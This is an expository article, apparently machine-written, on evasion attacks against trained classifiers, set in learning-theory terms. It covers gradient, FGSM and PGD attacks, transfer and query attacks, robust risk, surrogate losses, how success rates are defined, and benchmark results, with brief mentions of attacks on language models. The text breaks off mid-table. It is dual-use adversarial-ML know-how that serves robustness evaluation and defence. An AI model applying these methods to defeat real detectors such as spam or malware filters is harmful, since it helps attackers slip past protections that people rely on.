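# Evasion attacks on classifiers in the terms of learning theory

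## What an evasion attack is, and the learning theory needed to describe it

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier predicts the wrong label. The altered input is usually called an adversarial example. The change is usually small, such as a few extra words in an email or a shift in an image's pixels too slight for a person to notice. Evasion happens at test time, after training, whereas in poisoning the attacker interferes with training itself, for instance by planting bad examples in the training data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates early demonstrations of evasion against linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently showed that an attacker can also produce adversarial examples against neural networks by following the gradient of the classifier's output.

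Suppose a spam filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights in a message, and marks the message as spam when the total is zero or more. One message totals 4. Its author can append harmless words, and the five most useful have these weights: "agenda" −2, "invoice" −1.5, "regards" −1, "minutes" −1, "Tuesday" −0.5. Adding "agenda" and "invoice" brings the total down to 0.5, which is still spam. Adding "regards" as well brings it to −0.5, so the message gets through, although a human reader would still call it spam.

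### The attack as an optimization problem

A classifier h is a function that assigns a label to every input x, and y is the true label of x. The perturbation set U(x) contains the inputs that the attacker may substitute for x. It is often a ball, the set of all points within distance r of x, and r is then the attacker's budget. In the spam example, the distance is the number of added words. For images, a common choice is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, sets r at 16/255, so no pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 changes by more than 16.

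A ball is a convenient choice of U(x), but it does not fit some applications. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a published version of the 2013 work. An attacker cannot safely remove content from such a file, and adding content may shift several of the detector's features at once. The choice of U(x) is therefore a modelling decision, and a theorem about one perturbation set may not hold for an attacker with a different one.

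Two optimization problems are standard:

- *Smallest change.* Minimize the distance from x to x′, subject to h(x′) ≠ y.
- *Largest loss within the budget.* Maximize the loss of h at (x′, y), subject to x′ ∈ U(x).

*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, calls these minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks. It describes a fixed-budget attack as minimizing an attack loss, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. In the spam example, the smallest change that evades the filter is three words. With a budget of five, the largest-loss attacker adds all five words and reaches a score of −2. Biggio and colleagues gave a good reason for adding the extra two words, which is that the defender can defeat an attack that only just crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold a little. If the defender moves the threshold from 0 to −1, the filter catches the three-word version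 but still misses the five-word version.

Finding the smallest successful change to each input gives an evaluator more information, however. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out that it gives the classifier's accuracy under attack for any budget chosen afterwards. If the smallest successful changes to five messages are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 6 words, an attacker with r = 2 evades the filter on two of the five and an attacker with r = 3 on four. A fixed-budget run at r = 3 gives only the second figure.

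Both problems can be solved exactly for a linear filter, but exact solutions for a neural network generally take more computation. The condition h(x′) ≠ y has no useful gradient, so attackers optimize a smooth surrogate loss instead, and gradient descent on that loss may stop at a local optimum. A successful attack proves that U(x) contains an error, but when an attack fails, a better search might still have found one. A measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on how often errors exist within the budget. Robust risk is the probability that such an error exists for a random example.

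Real attackers may not optimize. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images. The theory's attacker, who maximizes the loss over U(x), does at least as well as any real attacker limited to the same U(x).

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. Both optimization problems assume that the correct label for x′ is still y, but only some definitions of an error make this assumption.

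### What the attacker knows

How well an attacker can solve either problem depends on her knowledge of the classifier. Researchers usually distinguish three levels.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters. She can compute the gradient of the loss at any input and move the input in the direction that increases the loss. Few outsiders have this much access, but evaluators assume it when they want to test the worst case.

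An attacker who can only query the classifier submits inputs and reads the outputs. Some services return a confidence score for each class, and she can use small differences in the scores to estimate the gradient, which she cannot compute directly. Others return only the label, so she has to trace the decision boundary by checking where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

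An attacker with no access to the target model computes the attack on a source model of her own and then uses the result against the target. If it succeeds there, the attack is said to transfer. Biggio and colleagues described how a spammer might collect emails from the same distribution as the filter's training data, train a substitute filter on them, and attack the substitute. If she can also query the real filter, labeling her emails with its outputs works better, so the second and third levels overlap.

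*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers know, made the ordering precise. Roughly, one piece of information dominates another if an efficient algorithm can compute the second from the first. Parameters dominate scores, because anyone with the parameters can run the model, and scores dominate labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. Knowledge of the training data or the training procedure lies outside this chain. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that attackers without access to the target can use such knowledge to make their attacks almost as potent as those of attackers with more access. "No access" therefore covers both an attacker with no inside knowledge and one who has a copy of the training set.

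Even so, the levels differ greatly for a simple attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a ten-step gradient attack on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, succeeded against that network on 99.6% of images. The same altered images succeeded 36.5% of the time against VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% of the time against ViT, a transformer with a quite different architecture.

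### Risk, hypothesis classes and sample size

Those percentages are averages over a sample of images, and learning theory is largely about what we can infer from such averages. It assumes an unknown probability distribution D over pairs (x, y). The learner has a sample S of N pairs drawn independently from D. A loss function assigns a number to each prediction. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The cross-entropy loss, common in training neural networks, is smooth and grows as the probability the model assigns to the true label falls.

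The population risk of h is its expected loss under D. For the zero-one loss this is the probability of an error, err_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]. The empirical risk err_S(h) is the average loss on the sample, and the difference |err_D(h) − err_S(h)| is the generalization gap. The learner chooses from a hypothesis class H, such as all linear filters over a given vocabulary. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the rule of choosing the member of H with the lowest empirical risk.

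When is the gap small? Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sets out the classical answer in steps. For a single classifier, fixed before anyone draws the sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P[ |err_S(h) − err_D(h)| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²).

ERM does not fix its classifier in advance, though. It looks through H for whatever did best on S, and the winner may owe its place to luck. The remedy is to demand a small gap for every member of H at once. If H is finite, one adds up the failure probabilities of its members, which multiplies the right-hand side by |H|. For the gap to stay within ε everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

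N ≥ (1/2ε²)·(ln 2|H| + ln 1/δ).

With ε = δ = 0.05, one classifier needs 738 examples, a class of a thousand needs 2,120, and a class of a million needs 3,501. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the class.

A uniform bound of this sort justifies ERM. Let ĥ be the classifier that ERM returns and h* the best in the class. Then err_D(ĥ) ≤ err_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ err_S(h*) + ε ≤ err_D(h*) + 2ε. The first and third inequalities use the uniform bound, and the second holds because ĥ minimizes the empirical risk.

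PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", defines which classes of classifiers are learnable. A class H is PAC learnable if, for every accuracy ε and confidence level 1 − δ, there is a sample size N(ε, δ) with which some algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a classifier with error at most ε. This guarantee must hold for every distribution of inputs and every target in H that could have supplied the labels. In the agnostic version, the labels need not come from a classifier in H, and the learner's error must be within ε of the lowest error achievable in H.

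Most classes of interest are infinite, so learning theory measures a class by how many different labelings it can produce on a finite set of points, rather than by how many classifiers it contains. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set that it shatters. One example is the class of classifiers on the real line that label a number positive when it lies in some interval [a, b]. Given two points, an interval can contain both, either one, or neither, so all four labelings are possible. Given three points, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. For half-planes it is 3, and for half-spaces in d dimensions it is d + 1.

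Past the VC dimension the number of labelings grows much more slowly than the number of conceivable ones. On ten points, intervals produce 56 labelings out of 1,024. The Sauer–Shelah lemma generalizes this: a class of VC dimension k produces at most a polynomial number of labelings on N points, of degree k. That number takes over the role of |H| in the argument above, and with labels from a target in H a sample of order

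(k·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

is enough for ERM. Conversely, if a class shatters arbitrarily large sets, the labels of points that the learner has not seen could be anything, and no algorithm can succeed on every distribution. A binary class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, a theorem of Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. The number of parameters is a poor guide to this. The classifiers sign(sin(ax)) have the single parameter a, and their VC dimension is infinite.

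Rademacher complexity measures the same kind of capacity on data from D rather than on the worst possible points. Draw a sample, give each example a random sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the classifier whose errors line up best with the signs:

R_N(H) = E[ sup over h in H of | (1/N)·Σᵢ σᵢ·1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] | ].

With probability at least 1 − δ, no generalization gap in H exceeds 2·R_N(H) + √(ln(2/δ)/2N). If H contains only one classifier, R_N is at most 1/√N and approaches 0 as the sample grows. If H can produce every pattern of errors on the sample, R_N is about one half, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

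Deep networks tend towards the second case. Zhao cites well-known experiments in which networks fitted random labels on real images almost perfectly. For networks with sign activations and p parameters, the classical upper bound on the VC dimension is of order p·log p, which is useless when p far exceeds N. Yet such networks predict well on new data. A theorem about evasion that rests on one of these quantities will therefore often give a vacuous numerical value for a modern network, and we can hope to learn from it only whether the success rate rises or falls when the class, the sample or the budget changes.

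### Counting successes

An attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the target mispredicts. Authors differ over which inputs to count in the denominator, and for transfer attacks they also differ over the numerator.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs. The source and target classifiers are both correct on 900 of them, and the target is wrong on the other 100 with or without an attack. The attack fools the source on 800 of the 900 and the target on 400, including 380 that also fool the source. The transfer rate is 400/900, or 44.4%, over all 900 inputs, and 380/800, or 47.5%, over only the 800 that fool the source.

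Other definitions of the rate give different figures. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divides by the size of the whole data set, and Wang and colleagues likewise divide by the total number of adversarial examples. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only the manipulated images that the target detector recognized as manipulated before the attack, to keep the detector's ordinary mistakes out of the rate. *TRS* (2021), which studies how to train ensembles that resist transfer, uses the joint probability that both models are right before the attack and both wrong after it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, uses the corresponding conditional probability.

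| Successes | Denominator | Rate in the example | Convention of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target wrong after the attack | All 1,000 inputs | 50.0% | *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*; Wang and colleagues |
| Target wrong after the attack | The 900 that the target had right | 44.4% | *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* |
| Both right before, both wrong after | All 1,000 inputs | 38.0% | *TRS* |
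| Both right before, both wrong after | The 800 that fooled the source | 47.5% | Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny |

One run of one attack can thus have a success rate anywhere from 38% to 50%, depending on how the rate is defined. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny rightly objects that the joint probability mixes transfer with the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on the source. If a weaker attack fools the source on 400 inputs, 190 of which also fool the target, the joint rate halves to 19.0% while the conditional rate stays at 47.5%. The conditional rate also suits an attacker who can test her inputs on the source and send only those that work there. This selection helps considerably in the example, where only 20 of the 100 inputs on which the attack failed against the source fooled the target. The relevant rate for the target's operator, who wants to know how many errors to expect in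 total, is the rate over all inputs.

That last rate can mislead when the target is already inaccurate on unaltered inputs. One of the networks Wang and colleagues attack was adversarially trained, meaning that its training data included attacked inputs with their correct labels. Replacing the plain ten-step attack with a stronger method raises the success rate from 36.5% to 87.8% against VGG-16, but only from 39.7% to 42.9% against the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs somewhat, so most of the roughly 40% success rate against that network is probably error that existed before the attack. Taken at face value, the figures would make the plain attack look more effective against the adversarially trained network than against VGG-16.

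A low transfer rate is weak evidence that attacks transfer poorly if the target also resists direct attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* therefore reports white-box and transfer rates separately, along with a normalized transfer rate for comparing targets that differ in robustness.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper about attacks on language models, makes the general point that two success rates are comparable only if the population quantities they estimate are comparable. More data does not make different quantities comparable. For 900 independent inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 4.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and this margin shrinks as inputs are added. The difference between 44.4% and 47.5% comes from the definitions and would remain however many inputs were used.

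Testing more inputs also doesn't show how the attack would do against other targets. Even if all 900 are a fair sample from D, they leave open what it would do to a classifier that nobody tried. An attacker with a dozen source models is therefore like a learner with a dozen examples, because she optimizes on the models she has and then meets one she has not seen. An attacker who knows only that the target belongs to some class H needs an input that works against every classifier in H. An attacker who relies on queries is limited by how many she can make, and one with full access to a single classifier only has to search U(x). For each attack, then, we can ask what the attacker maximizes over (inputs, queries, classifiers in a class, or a sample of models) and which learning-theoretic quantity that produces.

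## Attacking one known classifier: worst-case loss and margin

An attacker who knows the classifier completely only has to search the perturbation set U(x). In 2013 Biggio and colleagues described how to do this with gradients for any classifier whose score is differentiable. Earlier evasion attacks had covered only linear classifiers and others with a convex decision region. The cases where the gradient method failed help clarify what a success rate measures.

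### The gradient attack of 2013

Let g(x) be the classifier's score, with g(x) ≥ 0 meaning "malicious". The attacker starts from a malicious sample x₀ and solves

minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ r,

where d is a distance that suits the application. This is the largest-loss problem with the sign reversed. At each step she computes the gradient of g, moves a fixed distance in the opposite direction, and projects the point back onto the edge of the allowed region if it has left it. She stops when further steps barely lower the objective.

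Training constrains g only where there are training data, however. Elsewhere the score is more or less arbitrary, and the descent may end on a plateau where the sample still counts as malicious. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term to the objective:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n)·Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n samples that the classifier labels legitimate. The kernel k is large when x is close to xᵢ and shrinks with distance at a rate set by h, so the sum estimates how densely legitimate samples lie around x. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how strongly the term pulls the attack towards dense regions. Biggio and colleagues called this term the mimicry component. It makes the route to a low score less direct, so the attacker may need a larger budget.

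They first demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 100 images of 3s and 7s, then altered a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. With λ = 0, the SVM reliably misclassified the altered image, though it hardly looked like a 7. With λ = 10, the SVM's score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

The second test used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, and the detectors took counts of about 100 keywords as input. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, and r was the number added. Biggio and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files, then measured the share of malicious files it missed. Linear SVMs missed nearly all the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions, while SVMs with curved boundaries did better. A linear score has the same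 gradient everywhere, so the attack on a linear SVM kept adding the most useful keyword (usually "/Linearized") until its count reached a cap, then moved to the next.

Neural networks appeared much more robust than either, but only because the search was weak. Their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so for most malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps. With λ = 500, the mimicry term gave the descent a direction to follow, and the attack evaded the networks far more often. The same term lowered the success rate against linear SVMs, because the plain gradient was already the best direction.

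### Robust risk

Robust risk separates the classifier's weakness from the attack's, because it doesn't depend on any particular search. To write it as an expected loss, take the zero-one loss at the worst point of U(x):

max over x′ in U(x) of 1[h(x′) ≠ y].

This equals 1 if U(x) contains an error and 0 otherwise, so its average over D is the robust risk:

R_U(h) = E[ max over x′ in U(x) of 1[h(x′) ≠ y] ] = P[ h(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in U(x) ].

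*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) calls this expectation the "adversarial classification risk", and *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) uses "adversarial risk" for the same expectation with a general loss.

A real attack A takes an example (x, y) and returns one point A(x, y) in U(x). The loss at that point cannot exceed the maximum over U(x), so for every example

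1[h(A(x, y)) ≠ y] ≤ max over x′ in U(x) of 1[h(x′) ≠ y].

Averaging both sides over D shows that the attack's success rate on the full distribution is a lower bound on the robust risk, as already mentioned. The two are equal only if the attack finds an error almost everywhere that one exists. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point in terms of accuracy. Accuracy under a real attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and stronger attacks tighten it.

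An attack's success rate also depends on which inputs it is measured over. Let e be the ordinary error rate and v the share of correctly classified inputs for which the classifier makes an error somewhere in U(x). If U(x) contains x itself, the robust risk is R_U(h) = e + (1 − e)·v. With e = 10% and v = 50%, it is 55%. An evaluator who attacks only correctly classified inputs gets a lower bound on v, and this is also a lower bound on the robust risk because v is never larger than the robust risk. The bound can fail if she keeps only inputs that already fooled another model, because these may be unusually vulnerable. With a small test sample, her estimate can also exceed the robust risk by chance.

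Counting changed predictions differs slightly from counting errors. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, a theoretical study of attacks by paraphrase, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) point out that when a two-class classifier is already wrong on an input, an attack that flips its prediction corrects it. Robust risk counts that input as an error either way.

If an attack fails on all of n independent inputs, then with confidence 1 − δ its success rate on the whole distribution is at most 1 − δ^(1/n), which is about 3% for 100 inputs and 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that attack. To rule out errors throughout U(x), the attacker must try candidates so close together that no error large enough to matter fits between them. The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of directions in which she can move. If she knows the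 direction in which the score changes fastest, she only needs to search along that line, at least where the score is close to linear.

### Linear classifiers and the margin

For a linear classifier, the best direction of attack is known exactly. Let f(x) = w·x + b be the score, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of f(x). The margin is y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct and large when the score is also far from zero.

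An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget adds a vector t whose entries all lie between −r and r. This changes the margin by Σᵢ y·wᵢ·tᵢ. No term in the sum can be lower than −r·|wᵢ|, and she reaches that value by choosing tᵢ = −r·y·sign(wᵢ). She can choose every entry independently, so

min over t of y·f(x + t) = y·f(x) − r·‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For a positive example, the worst score is therefore the clean score minus r·‖w‖₁.

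For w = (2, −1), b = 0 and x = (1, 1) with label +1, the clean score is 2 − 1 = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 3. The worst-case score is therefore 1 − 3r, and the attacker can flip the predicted label once r exceeds 1/3. At r = 0.4, the attacker moves x to (0.6, 1.4), where the score is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) derives the same worst-case shift from the duality of norms, which also covers other kinds of ball. If r limits the Euclidean length of t, the shift is r times the Euclidean length of w, and the example flips when r exceeds 1/√5 (about 0.45). If r limits the sum of the absolute changes, the shift is r times the largest absolute weight, and the example flips when r exceeds 0.5. The ℓ∞ attacker needs the smallest r because she can change every coordinate by r at once.

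It follows that the robust risk of a linear classifier is just the probability of a small margin:

R_U(h) = P[ y·f(x) ≤ r·‖w‖₁ ],

if we count a score of exactly zero as an error. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, state the Euclidean version: when w has length 1, the robust zero-one loss is 1 exactly when the margin is at most r. The attack amounts to moving the threshold from 0 to r.

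Dividing the margin by ‖w‖₁ gives the smallest budget that brings an input to the decision boundary. Robust risk, as a function of r, is the cumulative distribution function of this smallest budget. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use this to estimate vulnerability at all budgets at once. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the curve measured on n inputs stays within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the true curve at every budget, with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same error bound at a single budget, so the bound is no looser for covering every budget. The guarantee requires exact margins and a classifier chosen without looking at the sample. If the classifier was chosen using the sample, the bound includes a VC dimension, as it does for empirical risk minimization.

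The paper's own setting is a language model with a linear final layer. For each text, it takes the ordinary margin and subtracts a first-order estimate of the largest shift that a paraphrase within the budget can cause. This gives the linear formula with a penalty that varies with the input, and it holds only for budgets small enough that the first-order approximation is accurate.

The same approximation yields a simple attack on neural networks. The gradient of the loss at x takes the place of w, and the attacker moves every coordinate by r in the direction of the gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is optimal for a two-class linear classifier, but on a network the gradient may change well within distance r of x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and projecting back into U(x) whenever a step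 leaves it.

### Why attackers optimize a surrogate

A surrogate must supply the slope that the zero-one loss lacks without changing the answer. This is easy with two classes. If the surrogate is φ(y·f(x′)) and φ is strictly decreasing, the loss is largest where the margin is smallest, so every such φ has the same maximizer in U(x). Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, use the corresponding identity for the values, that the largest loss over the ball is φ of the smallest margin. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) and the exponential loss e^(−m) therefore lead to the same attack if the attacker can solve the problem exactly. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) is decreasing only up to m = 1, so if every point in U(x) has a margin above 1, the loss and its gradient are both zero throughout.

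Losses with the same maximizer may still differ in how easy they are to optimize. The networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked computed an internal score s(x) and passed it through a sigmoid, g = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). By the chain rule, the gradient of g contains the factor g(1 − g), which is about 0.000045 at s = 10. Because g increases with s, minimizing s leads to the same best point as minimizing g and avoids that factor, although saturated hidden units may still slow the attack.

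With three or more classes, two reasonable surrogates can disagree about which point is best. A network produces one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest. If z is the vector of logits and y the true class, the cross-entropy loss is log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − z_y). Compare two points in U(x), listing the true class first:

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Largest wrong logit minus true logit | Prediction |
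|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.9, 1.9) | 1.03 | −0.1 | right |
| (2, 2.1, −5) | 0.74 | +0.1 | wrong |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy prefers the first point and fails, although the second would have succeeded. Cross-entropy depends on the probability that the model gives the true class, and two wrong classes can reduce that probability considerably without either becoming more probable than the true class. For a correct prediction among K classes, the true class has probability at least 1/K, so the loss is at most log K. For a wrong prediction, it has probability at most 1/2, so the loss is at least log 2. These ranges meet only at log 2 when K = 2, but when K = 1,000 they overlap from 0.69 to 6.9, and a loss in that interval doesn't determine whether the attack has worked.

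Ties aside, the logit difference, the largest wrong logit minus the true one, is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, so its maximum over U(x) is positive exactly when U(x) contains an error. The logit difference has a kink wherever the leading wrong class changes. The attacker can avoid these kinks by maximizing zⱼ − z_y separately for each wrong class j and keeping the best result. Attack libraries offer both losses, along with a ratio version that divides the difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits so that rescaling all the logits has no effect. Gradient ascent may still miss the maximum with any of these methods.

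### Surrogates in training

A separate body of theory studies surrogate losses for robust training. An attacker maximizes the loss over inputs to a fixed classifier, whereas a learner chooses the classifier and wants low surrogate risk to imply low robust risk. A surrogate is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum also has robust risk approaching its minimum. Calibration is a similar condition applied to one input at a time.

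In ordinary two-class learning, a convex loss that is differentiable at zero is consistent if it slopes downwards there, as the logistic loss does. This no longer holds under attack. Bao and colleagues proved that no convex loss is then calibrated for linear classifiers. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that no convex loss is calibrated or consistent when the learner may choose any measurable function.

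Frank and Niles-Weed give a short counterexample. The inputs are uniformly distributed over a ball of radius a, the labels are fair coin flips, and r = 2a, so the attacker can move any input to any other. A constant prediction has robust risk 1/2, the best possible. A classifier with score 1/n at the center of the ball and −1/n everywhere else has robust risk 1, because the attacker can always reach a score of the wrong sign. Yet this classifier's worst-case surrogate loss is only φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0) as n grows, and for a convex φ no classifier can do better than φ(0) on these data. Training can therefore drive the surrogate risk toward its minimum while the robust risk remains 1.

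The trouble comes from scores close to zero. They are cheap under a convex loss when the label is uncertain, but a small change to the input can reverse their sign. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that, under mild assumptions, a loss is consistent exactly when

min over α of (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2 < φ(0),

where the minimum may be a limit. One loss that qualifies equals 1 for negative margins and falls in a straight line to 0 at some margin ρ. The average of its values at ρ and −ρ is 1/2, while its value at zero is 1, so scores near zero are never optimal.

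These definitions are easy to get wrong. Bao and colleagues stated that calibration implies consistency, then withdrew the statement in a corrigendum after Awasthi and colleagues found a counterexample. Awasthi and colleagues also concluded that no continuous surrogate is consistent without assumptions on the data. This does not contradict Frank and Niles-Weed, because Awasthi and colleagues restrict the learner to particular hypothesis classes and count a score of zero as an error under either label, whereas Frank and Niles-Weed allow all measurable functions and assign a score of zero to one class.

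The negative results concern the worst-case distribution, so they may not apply to a given data set. Bao and colleagues showed that convex losses can be calibrated if the label probabilities stay away from one half. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) argues that earlier counterexamples used a single, atypical distribution, and relates failure on other distributions to whether the classifier with the lowest robust risk is unique. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, bounds how fast the robust risk falls as the surrogate risk falls. The choice of loss can matter in practice. In an illustration by Bao and colleagues, 10.4% of points lay within 0.1 of the boundary of the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss, compared with 1.2% under a calibrated, non-convex loss.

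These results don't change anything for the attacker. Logistic loss is convex and therefore inconsistent for robust training, but with two classes, a perturbation that maximizes it is an optimal attack on a fixed classifier. How robust risk behaves when a learner minimizes it on a sample is a separate question.

### How reliable are attack evaluations?

If a success rate is a lower bound, a badly implemented attack makes a classifier look safer than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the findings of AttackBench, a project that ran 102 attacks on nine networks under a common limit on computation. For each network, the project plotted accuracy against perturbation budget under every attack, then took the lowest accuracy at each budget to form an envelope. An attack's optimality score measures how close its curve comes to this envelope, with 100%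 for a perfect match.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small color images, one version of a PGD-type attack called APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in another public library, ART, scored 26% on the same networks. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. Someone who ran only the weaker version could have mistaken a software problem for robustness. Running several attacks and counting an input as lost when any of them succeeds is a sensible precaution, since it can only raise the lower bound on the worst-case loss. The result is still only a lower bound, because an attack outside the collection might do better.

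### Attacks compared with random noise

Robust risk depends on whether U(x) contains any errors, while the risk from noise depends on how much of U(x) consists of errors. A classifier can therefore be easy to attack but rarely upset by noise. Attack success is sometimes used to measure safety in the absence of an attacker, which assumes that the two risks go together. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) was an early attempt to quantify the difference between them for linear classifiers.

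The linear formula shows how much more an attack can shift the score than random noise does. Suppose all d weights have the same absolute value c. The attacker shifts the score by r·c·d. Noise drawn uniformly between −r and r in each coordinate shifts it by an amount with standard deviation r·c·√(d/3), because most of the changes cancel. The ratio of the attacker's shift to this standard deviation is √(3d). For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so the attack shifts the score by about 672 standard deviations of the noise. The best of 700,000 random draws would shift it by only about five standard deviations.

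Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, ran a search of that size on ResNet-50, trying up to 700,000 random perturbations per image and counting a failure if any of them changed a correct prediction. The failure rate stayed well below that of gradient attacks except at large budgets. He then tested perturbations between random noise and an attack. Given an attack's direction v, he drew Gaussian noise with mean κ·v, rescaled it to the size of the attack, and recorded how often the classifier erred. At κ = 0 the noise is undirected, and as κ grows it approaches the attack. The table gives his results for 2,000 ImageNet images with r = 4/255 and κ of about 19, where the noise points only slightly towards the attack. DN is Rossolini's own attack, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

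| Attack | ResNet-50: attack success | ResNet-50: errors under leaning noise | ViT-B: attack success | ViT-B: errors under leaning noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.9% | 9.4% | 64.5% | 4.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100.0% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.9% |
| DN | 99.0% | 10.6% | 78.2% | 4.5% |

PGD finds the most errors of the three attacks, but those errors occupy the narrowest regions. FGSM finds fewer, but noise in its general direction causes errors several times as often as noise in PGD's. Someone worried about noise would therefore want nearly the reverse of a ranking by success rate. Rossolini also found that the images most at risk from nearly undirected noise were mostly ones on which the model already had low confidence. PGD is still the better choice for estimating robust risk, since a single error in U(x) is enough to count as a failure at x.

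Random noise can come closer to matching a deliberate attack on tables, which have far fewer coordinates. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked three detectors of malicious network traffic: TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which predict from labeled rows supplied with the query, and XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. They trained a small neural network to imitate each detector's output probabilities, ran a 50-step PGD attack on the imitation, and tested the altered rows on the real detector. As a control, they added uniform noise with the same budget, measured in standard deviations of each feature. The success rates for the attack and the noise count only rows that the detector classified correctly before the change.

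On the CIC-IDS2017 data set, the attack beat noise by up to 38.0 percentage points against TabPFN-2.5 and 38.5 against XGBoost. Against TabICL, its lead fell from 35.1 points at r = 0.05 to 0.6 at r = 0.5. On the N-BaIoT data set, its lead against TabICL grew from 0.1 points at r = 0.05 to 51.4 at r = 0.5. XGBoost mispredicted 64.7% of attacked rows and 26.1% of noisy rows on N-BaIoT at the largest budget.

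A high success rate against TabICL on CIC-IDS2017 is therefore evidence of errors within the budget, but at r = 0.5 an attacker hardly needs to optimize to find them. The linear model suggests a possible reason. With the 75 features of that data set and equal weights, the attack shifts the score by only 15 times the standard deviation of the shift that noise causes, so a budget about ten times what the attacker needs also brings noise close to the boundary. The success rates may also understate what a direct attack would achieve, because this attack went through an imitation. But Nassiri and colleagues let it change every feature freely, and some of the altered rows may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

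## Reaching the region where the classifier is wrong

Robust risk, as defined so far, compares the prediction at the altered input x′ with the original input's label y. This makes sense if the alteration cannot change the correct label. If it can, one has to decide what counts as an error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorted the definitions of error then in use into three groups.

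### Three definitions of a successful attack

Let c be the function that gives every input its true label, so that y = c(x). An attacker who replaces x with x′ succeeds

- under the *prediction-change* definition if h(x′) ≠ h(x);
- under the *original-label* definition if h(x′) ≠ c(x);
- under the *error-region* definition if h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

Suppose a courier counts a parcel as heavy if it weighs 20 kg or more, but a classifier has learned a threshold of 22 kg. A sender can add or remove up to 3 kg of contents.

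| Change | True label | Prediction | Prediction change | Original label | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
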